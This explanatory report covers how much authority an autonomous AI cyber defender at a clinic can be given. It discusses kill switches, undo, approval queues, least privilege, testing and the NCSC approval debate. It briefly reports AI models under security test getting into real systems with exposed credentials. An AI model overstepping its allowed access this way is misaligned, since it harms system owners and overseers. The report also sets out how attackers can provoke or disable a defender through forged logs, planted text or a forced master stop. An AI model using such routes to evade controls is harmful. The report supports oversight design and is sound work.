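*Constrained-Action AI Remediation for SIEM/XDR via a NeMo-Guardrails Proxy* (2026) describes a similar design. The model picks an intention from a closed list, and other software fills in a prepared command and checks each part before sending it. Like the fixed form for models that read logs, this blocks planted commands but not false verdicts. The paper notes that in a factory or power plant, a mistaken response could trip a relay or stop a controller.

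### Permissions and protected machines

On 1 May 2026, cybersecurity agencies from the Five Eyes, the intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, published joint guidance on AI agents. The guidance, *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (Australian Signals Directorate, 2026), advises organisations to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. Isolating the records server is both risky and sensitive. The FBI's later advice to isolate affected machines automatically seems to conflict with this, but the joint guidance mainly concerns agents built on language models. A clinic could follow both by letting fixed rules isolate machines and using a language model only to investigate.

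The guidance emphasises least privilege, which means giving an agent only the permissions its task requires. It recommends temporary credentials for high-impact actions and a fresh permission check for every request, because an attacker can exploit an outdated approval. Agents should also be unable to change their own permissions or write to the logs. The guidance warns about the "confused deputy", a trusted program that someone tricks into doing what they have no permission to do themselves. A defence system that an attacker provokes into isolating part of the network fits this description.

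Least privilege is probably the hardest of these controls for an attacker to exploit, but if every command needs a new credential, an intruder who disables the service that issues credentials also stops the defender from responding. The clinic could keep a separate emergency credential that works only for isolating desktops.

Exempting particular machines from the defender's responses is riskier. Larsen and Haile recommended rules to stop a system from blocking common internet services, trading partners and internal resources. But an attacker who forges one of those addresses can then attack without being blocked. If the clinic forbids its defender to isolate the records server, an intruder who reaches that server can't be cut off from the network. The defender should still be able to use milder responses there, such as refusing new administrator logins or stopping large outbound transfers.

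### Limits on speed and staged responses

Limiting how often the defender may act also limits the damage from forged alarms. If it may isolate the records server only once a week, an extortionist can cause at most $20,000 of damage a week with forged alarms. But the extortionist could also use up the week's isolation with a forgery on Monday and attack the server on Tuesday. Ptacek and Newsham described a similar trick, in which fake attacks fill a router's limited space for filters and leave no room to block a real one. The clinic should count desktop and server isolations separately, and have the defender phone the technician when it reaches a limit.

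Staged action starts with a mild response and uses a harsher one only if the evidence gets stronger. Suppose blocking desktop 47 from the records server would prevent 80 per cent of the expected loss, but would cost $100 if the alarm was false.

| Response | Cost if wrong | Loss averted | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Isolate the server at once | $20,000 | $200,000 | 9% |
| First block desktop 47 from the server | $100 | $160,000 | 0.06% |
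| Then isolate the server | $20,000 | $40,000 | 33% |

The mild response is worth using on very weak evidence. Once it is in place, isolating the server averts only the remaining $40,000, so the defender needs much stronger evidence to justify isolation. A forgery that would have shut down the server now usually causes only $100 of damage. But the mild response also warns a real intruder, who may start encrypting files from another machine before the defender isolates the server.

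The guidance recommends basing safeguards on an action's likely impact and how easy it is to reverse. It calls for human approval where mistakes could do serious damage, such as when resetting systems or deleting critical records, and for people rather than the agent to decide which actions need approval. An attacker can exploit an approval step by flooding the technician with requests or by attacking when nobody is available.

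### Undo and the master stop

The Army wants an "undo" feature that reverses the commands its agents trigger. The commands on its list cover seven functions, some easier to reverse than others. Removing a temporary firewall block takes seconds, but removing a software patch can take much longer and may reopen the flaw it fixed. At the clinic, undo could reconnect the records server, but it could not bring back a patient who went home because the doctor had no records.

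An intruder could use an undo function to reverse a correct response. The extortionist might phone the technician, pretend to be the receptionist and ask for desktop 47 to be reconnected. If isolation ended automatically after an hour, the extortionist could wait. The clinic should therefore let short blocks on outside addresses expire automatically but require someone to inspect an isolated machine before reconnecting it.

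The Army also requires a "master kill switch" that can stop pending autonomous actions at higher tiers within seconds. This would help if a faulty agent started isolating one machine after another, but it would help less in an outage like CrowdStrike's, because a crashed machine can't receive a stop command.

A master stop is also the most useful of these controls to an attacker, because it can disable the defender everywhere at once. An attacker might not need to steal access to it. By causing enough false isolations in one morning, they might persuade the technician to use it, just as administrators once switched off automatic blocking after users complained. The guidance recommends that agents stop by themselves and refer uncertain cases to a person, which carries a similar risk because an intruder can create uncertainty on purpose.

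Ptacek and Newsham distinguish between systems that "fail open" and "fail closed". When a fail-open system stops working, the network stays available but unprotected, whereas a fail-closed system keeps the network protected by cutting off access. The clinic's master stop could combine the two by preventing new isolations, keeping existing ones in place, leaving the detectors running, and sending every further response to the technician for approval. Separate stops for desktops, servers and accounts would make a provoked stop less damaging.

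Someone also needs to know that shutting the defender down is their decision. Britain's NCSC advises organisations to settle who has that authority before they deploy an agent, according to CyberMaterial. The clinic should protect the stop control with a different password from the defender's console, and alert a second person whenever anyone uses the control. Changes to the confidence thresholds should trigger the same alert, because an intruder at the console could disable the defender more quietly by setting them all to 100 per cent.

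## Testing an autonomous defender and deciding how much authority to give it

The clinic can't choose sensible thresholds and limits for its defender until it knows how often the defender is right and how much harm its mistakes do. A vendor's demonstration is weak evidence of either, since the vendor picked the attack.

### What a test has to measure

A test of an autonomous defender has to measure how much service people lose as well as the share of attacks stopped, because a defender could stop every attack by disconnecting every machine. *Autonomous Cyber Defence* (Lohn, Knack and colleagues, 2023), the British edition of CSET's joint report with the Turing Institute, warns that an agent told only to keep malware off all systems may do so by turning them off.

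Suppose defender A stops 19 of 20 attacks but wrongly isolates 30 desktops a month, while defender B stops 17 of 20 and wrongly isolates one. A missed attack costs the clinic $200,000 and a wrongful isolation costs $100. With one attack a year, A's expected annual cost is

0.05 × 200,000 + 360 × 100 = $46,000,

and B's is

0.15 × 200,000 + 12 × 100 = $31,200.

With ten attacks a year, the costs become $136,000 and $301,200, and A is much the better choice.

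Testers should measure response time from the intruder's first action, because a defender that responds one second after an alert is little help if the alert came two hours late.

The test also needs attackers that the designers did not prepare for, including some that attack the defender itself with forged logs, hostile text, floods of false alerts or stolen credentials. The specialists whom Lohn and colleagues interviewed also wanted evidence that people can stay in control. The defender should record its decisions and reasons, show operators what is happening, and let them redirect or stop it. The clinic could test the stop control by pressing it halfway through an exercise and counting the commands the defender still sends.

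### From replayed attacks to a live network

The simplest test repeats a known attack. Because the attack is the same each time, an engineer can attribute a different result to the defence. Replaying recorded traffic is the weakest version of this test, because the recording continues unchanged after the defender blocks the sender. A script that attacks real machines is better because it fails when it is blocked, but it won't look for another way in.

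Simulation can run thousands of attacks quickly, which makes it useful for comparing policies and searching for rare failures. But besides the faults already described in reinforcement-learning studies, a simulator can leave out most of a defender's job. Lohn and colleagues compared several simulators with a standard list of defensive commands and found that the simulators included only a small fraction of the possible kinds of action.

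A cyber range uses real operating systems and network software, and can expose a firewall rule that does nothing because another rule overrides it. But it lacks the clinic's patients and the odd habits of its staff. GCHQ acknowledged in an interview for BCS's *Securing the age of AI* that test environments "inevitably differ from operational reality", and that testing every vulnerability is unrealistic.

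Engineers must also isolate the test range and keep real passwords out of it. Martin reports in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (2026) that in the summer of 2026, AI models undergoing security tests got into real systems, mostly through basic methods such as reusing exposed credentials. The models came from four developers: OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google.

An adaptive red team studies how the defender responds and changes its attack to suit. The clinic could give a team $5,000 to make the defender isolate the records server by any means, including forged logs. If the team succeeds after spending $2,000, the clinic can enter that figure in its attack tree as a measured cost. A failure would show only that this team couldn't do it for $5,000.

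In shadow mode, the defender runs beside the technician with no power to act, and records what it would have done. A month at the clinic would produce about 30,000 alerts from real staff doing their normal work, which is the best available evidence on wrongful isolations. But the month might not include a single attack. Even if it did, the clinic wouldn't learn how the intruder would have reacted if the defender had isolated a machine. Someone also has to check each disagreement between the technician and the defender to find out which of them was right.

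### COHORT: repeating an attack after each fix

*COHORT* (Frydman, Zilberman and colleagues, 2026) combines replay with a cyber range. Its language-model agents use a report of a completed attack to harden the network against a repeat; they don't respond to live intrusions. One agent suggests a fix, a second turns it into device commands, and a third criticises the commands, for up to five rounds. Caldera, MITRE's tool for running scripted attacks, then repeats the original attack.

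A fix succeeded if the attack completed a smaller share of its steps and the infected machine could still reach another machine on the network and a site on the internet. The researchers tested four attacks (data theft, ransomware, spreading between machines, and smuggling data out through DNS lookups) on three networks. They repeated each combination five times, with up to ten fixes per run, and compared the full system with two simpler ones. All the agents used GPT-5.4 mini, and they attempted 1,782 fixes in total.

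| System | Successful fixes | Kept both connections working | Cost per fix | Time per fix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One agent doing everything | 10.7% | 92.0% | $0.09 | 60 seconds |
| Separate agents, no revision after criticism | 38.6% | 94.3% | $0.22 | 96 seconds |
| Separate agents, with revision | 46.7% | 88.0% | $0.47 | 124 seconds |

Dividing the work clearly helped, and it was cheap. But the 46.7 per cent success rate doesn't measure how many attacks were stopped, because a fix could count as a success by blocking one step of an attack that still reached its goal. When the researchers kept the full system's good fixes in place and added more, the share of attack steps that worked fell by about 52 percentage points by the fourth fix, then levelled off.

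The full system also broke a connection in 12 per cent of attempts, more often than either simpler system. Frydman and colleagues attribute this to the critic, which steered the system towards more aggressive controls.

Fixes on individual machines worked far better than fixes in the network. Restricting which programs an account could run succeeded in 82 per cent of 39 attempts, and general hardening of machines in 63 per cent of 341. Filtering traffic at network devices succeeded in only 6 per cent of 139. The failed filters often looked like good practice, but the agents had put them on the wrong device or placed a rule blocking traffic after one that allowed it. The critic could detect errors in the text of a command but not placement errors, which showed up only when the attack ran again.

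The connection checks are probably weakest for the fixes that did best. Some of these fixes removed permission to run common tools such as curl, which legitimate software also uses. Such a fix could break the clinic's booking page while both checks still passed. Frydman and colleagues say they did not test for slower service or broken applications.

The agents also read a report of the attack that the researchers later used to score their fixes, so they could tailor a fix to its exact steps. Some fixes still failed because they disabled one program when the attacker had an equivalent. An attacker who could change tools between runs would presumably defeat more fixes, but the researchers excluded attackers who adapt.

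PocketAgents, the defender that could only block network destinations, makes a useful comparison because it acted during an attack.

| Measure | COHORT | PocketAgents |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks stopped | 46.7% of fixes blocked at least one step | 13 of 18 attacks contained |
| Time taken | About two minutes per fix, after the attack | 26 to 76 seconds, not counting detection |
| Service lost | Two connection checks | No trials without an attack |
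| Unfamiliar attackers | Same script before and after each fix | One attack scenario |
| Attacks on the defender | Excluded | No hostile text or corrupted logs |

The last two rows matter most for deciding how much authority to give a defender, and neither experiment has anything to put in them.

### What 300 clean trials prove

Suppose the clinic tests its defender 300 times and it never fails. If the true failure rate is p and the trials are independent, the chance of that result is (1 − p)³⁰⁰. The 95 per cent upper bound is the value of p that makes this chance 5 per cent:

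p = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 0.0099,

or about 1 per cent. A handy approximation is 3 divided by the number of trials. One failure in the 300 would raise the bound to about 1.6 per cent.

A 1 per cent failure rate can be far too high. A defender that judges 1,000 harmless alerts a day and fails on 1 per cent of them wrongly isolates a machine ten times a day. To show with the same confidence that this happens no more than once a month, the clinic would need about 90,000 trials without a failure. Shadow mode could supply that many in three months, but a red team could not.

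Small experiments leave much more uncertainty. PocketAgents' 13 successes in 18 trials are compatible with a true success rate from about 47 to 90 per cent. In the test of decoys against ARTEX, the attacker never compromised the real application in 31 valid runs, which puts an upper bound of about 9 per cent on the true compromise rate.

Trials also have to be independent, and repeats of one scenario often aren't. COHORT's 1,782 attempts covered only 12 combinations of attack and network. If a defender's failures depend mainly on the combination, the number of independent trials is closer to 12, and 12 trials without a failure give an upper bound of 22 per cent on the failure rate.

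The bound applies only to cases drawn in the same way as those in the test, and an attacker looks for cases where the defender fails. Suppose the defender fails in 0.5 per cent of possible cases. It still has a 22 per cent chance of passing all 300 trials, since 0.995³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.22. An attacker who tries 1,000 random variations against a private copy of the defender has a better than 99 per cent chance of finding at least one that works, and can then reuse it at every clinic with the same defender.

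The clinic should therefore treat its 300 trials as evidence about accidents and ordinary attacks. For attackers who search for weaknesses in the defender, it needs the red team's result, the team's budget and what the team knew about the defender. A new model or a retrained detector puts both results in doubt, because they come from tests of the previous version.

### The dispute over human approval

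The basic argument against routine approval, given by Lohn and colleagues, is that an agent loses its speed advantage if it has to wait for a person at every step. The NCSC justified Cyber Shield on similar grounds. According to The Record, it said attackers can already use AI to cut the time needed for reconnaissance and finding flaws from weeks to minutes. In May 2026 GCHQ's director, Anne Keast-Butler, called for agentic AI in "machine speed cyber defense", SecurityWeek reported.

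The TechRadar opinion piece *Agentic attacks demand agentic defenses* goes further, arguing that defences must be as agentic as the attacks. But its main example is finding and fixing flaws before anyone exploits them, which can usually wait ten minutes for approval.

Dave Chismon of the NCSC made the opposing case in September, in *One does not simply defend agentically*. He argued that automated tools are good at pursuing clear signals of success, which attackers have because an exploit either works or it doesn't. Defenders often have no such signal. Failed attempts also hurt defenders more than attackers, because defenders act on live systems. A bad patch can take down the remote access system, and a bad firewall rule can stop part of the business.

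Chismon concluded that a person has to weigh each defensive action and take responsibility for it. He wrote that some board members would see little difference between a botched defence and a successful attack if either took down the company's systems, except that a botched defence would leave them someone to blame. According to Martin, Chismon advised starting with low-risk work, such as having AI summarise threat intelligence for analysts. He said that safe autonomous action was unsolved and that organisations should keep improving their security in traditional ways in the meantime.

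The argument about success signals is strongest for prevention. If nothing happens after the clinic installs a patch, the patch may have worked or nobody may have attacked. The argument is weaker for containment, because another machine can check within seconds whether desktop 47 is cut off. That check doesn't show whether cutting it off was right, though. Replaying an attack, as COHORT does, also gives agents a signal to work towards, but only for attacks that someone has already seen.

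Chismon is right that somebody has to be answerable, but that person need not approve every action. The technician could instead answer for the limits within which the defender acts. Other NCSC guidance allows for this. According to DIGIT, the guidance covers agents at the approval, veto and unsupervised levels. For riskier uses, it recommends human oversight, enforced technical controls and named people responsible for what the agent does.

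The argument from speed has limits too. Lohn and colleagues note that large transfers take time and that automated attackers may go slowly to avoid detection. Copying 500 gigabytes of patient records over a 100-megabit connection takes about 11 hours, so a technician who answers within ten minutes could prevent nearly all of the theft, but would be too late to save the minister's file, which would be gone in under a second. Lohn and colleagues also suggest that defenders could slow the network down during an attack, or switch to manual control, so that people can keep up. This would be easier at the clinic at two in the morning, when fewer people need the network, than at noon.

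Both sides would probably let software block an outside address on its own but make it ask a person before wiping a server. They are more likely to disagree about actions in between, such as isolating the records server at night. Whether the software should ask first in those cases depends on how much damage an intruder would do during the wait and how many of the software's mistakes the person would catch.

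### Do reviewers catch mistakes?

The earlier rule for acting without approval assumed that a technician who checks the evidence always gets it right. Let q be the share of wrongful actions that the technician catches, W the damage that a real intruder does during the wait, p the probability of a real attack and C the cost of a wrongful action. Waiting costs pW on average and saves q(1 − p)C. The defender should therefore act at once when

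p > qC / (qC + W).

With C at $20,000 and W at $10,000, the threshold is 67 per cent, as before, if the technician is a perfect reviewer. It falls to 50 per cent if the technician catches half the mistakes, and to 29 per cent if the technician catches a fifth. It falls further if the technician sometimes rejects a correct isolation. A poor reviewer is therefore a reason to lower the threshold at which the defender acts alone, or to find a better reviewer.

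There is little direct evidence about q in network defence. Several of the specialists interviewed for *Autonomous Cyber Defence* warned that operations would become too fast for people. Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Publishes Guidance on Securing Agentic AI Use* reports a similar warning from the NCSC, that problems are harder to spot when an agent acts faster than people can review. These warnings are sensible, but they don't measure q. Axelsson's evidence from power stations and paper mills is about operators who stop believing alarms, whereas a tired reviewer might approve everything.

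COHORT offers indirect evidence of how well engineers might review fixes. Its critic, a language model, reviewed firewall rules that looked correct and did not notice that they were in the wrong place. An engineer who knows the network might notice the mistake, but might also approve the rules because they follow good practice. Frydman and colleagues rely on engineers to review fixes before anyone uses them on a real network, but did not test how well engineers do this.

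The technician's workload depends on when the defender requests approval. If the technician had to approve a response to each of the clinic's 1,000 daily alerts, 30 seconds per alert would take more than eight hours and leave no time to consult a second source. If the defender requested approval only when two independent sensors agreed, there would be about 20 requests on a day with an attack and perhaps one on a quiet day. An intruder who can trigger both sensors could still cause many requests at once and hide a harmful one among them.

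A vendor could measure q by inserting known mistakes into the approval queue, much as airports add images of weapons to baggage scans to test the screeners. Varying the number of requests per hour would show how quickly reviewers get worse as their workload rises. The test should include forged evidence, because a reviewer who catches random errors may still believe a careful forgery.

### Authority by action, asset and reversibility

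The 2023 report proposed basing the level of autonomy on the complexity of the action and the impact of an error. Lohn and colleagues also suggested that the level might change with the threat, as the American military's DEFCON alert levels do, and that some actions might always need human authorisation. They noted that even human defenders rarely have full freedom to act without approval. At the time, companies decided how much autonomy their products had, and commercial secrecy made it hard for outsiders to judge those decisions.

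The NCSC's September post has a more detailed scheme for judging the risk of automating an action, based on the action's reach, impact, criticality, predictability and reversibility. The clinic could apply these tests by asking how much the action affects, what harm it could do, how important the affected system is, how sure the clinic is of the result, and how easily someone can undo it.

| Action | Reach | Possible harm | Criticality | Predictability | Reversibility | Authority |
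|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Block an outside address for an hour | One address | A patient can't book online | Low | High | Ends by itself | Unsupervised |
| Isolate a reception desktop | One machine | A receptionist stops work | Low | High | Easy after inspection | Unsupervised at night, veto by day |
| Disable an administrator's account | Every machine it manages | Nobody can make repairs | High | Medium | Easy if a second administrator exists | Approval |
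| Isolate the records server | The whole clinic | A doctor can't check an allergy | High | High | Quick to reconnect, but missed care stays missed | Approval if someone is on call, otherwise only on independent evidence |
| Install an untested patch on the records server | The whole clinic | The server crashes | High | Low | May take hours | Approval after a test on a copy |

This is better than giving the whole defender one level of autonomy, which would either make the technician approve every blocked address or let the defender take down the records server without approval. A scheme based only on the type of action would also treat isolating a desktop and isolating the records server alike, because both use the same command.

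The clinic shouldn't average the five ratings, because a narrow reach doesn't make up for an action that nobody can undo. It also has to consider actions together. Isolating one desktop rates well on all five, but isolating 200 would close the clinic, so the clinic still needs the earlier limits on how often the defender may act. The predictability rating should be based on evidence from testing, because COHORT's failed firewall rules would probably have earned a high rating from anyone who only read them.

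The NCSC advises organisations to put resilience and reversibility ahead of efficiency until standards and security tools improve, according to Information Security Buzz. The clinic could first run the defender in shadow mode, then let it block addresses, then let it isolate desktops at night. Before each step, it would need to decide which results would justify moving to the next step and which would return the defender to an earlier one. Otherwise the clinic could easily mistake a few quiet months for proof that the defender is safe.

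### The missing measurements

More research on autonomous defence is easiest to justify when it would supply a missing number that would change a decision. One such number is the share of mistakes that reviewers catch, which moves the clinic's threshold from 67 to 29 per cent in the example above. Another is the damage that real attacks do in their first minute, ten minutes and hour. Without it, nobody can tell from claims about machine speed which actions are too urgent to wait for approval.

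Researchers also need tests in which attackers adapt and target the defender, and which record the resources each success takes. The same tests should be run with human defenders and simple rules for comparison. Frydman and colleagues leave the comparison with human experts as an open question, so it is not yet known whether a 46.7 per cent success rate is better or worse than a security engineer would achieve in the same conditions.

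In the post, Chismon promised a research agenda on AI for cyber defence, and in October the NCSC added an AI chapter to its book of research problems. Some of the work can be done with existing methods. For example, a vendor could run its defender in shadow mode at fifty clinics for a month, which would give 1,500 clinic-days of data. If the defender never proposed wrongly isolating a records server in that time, the upper bound on the rate of such mistakes would be 0.2 per cent per clinic per day, or about 0.7 per clinic each year. The vendor would have to allow for mistakes that affect many clinics at once, such as those caused by a bad update, and repeat the test with forged evidence.
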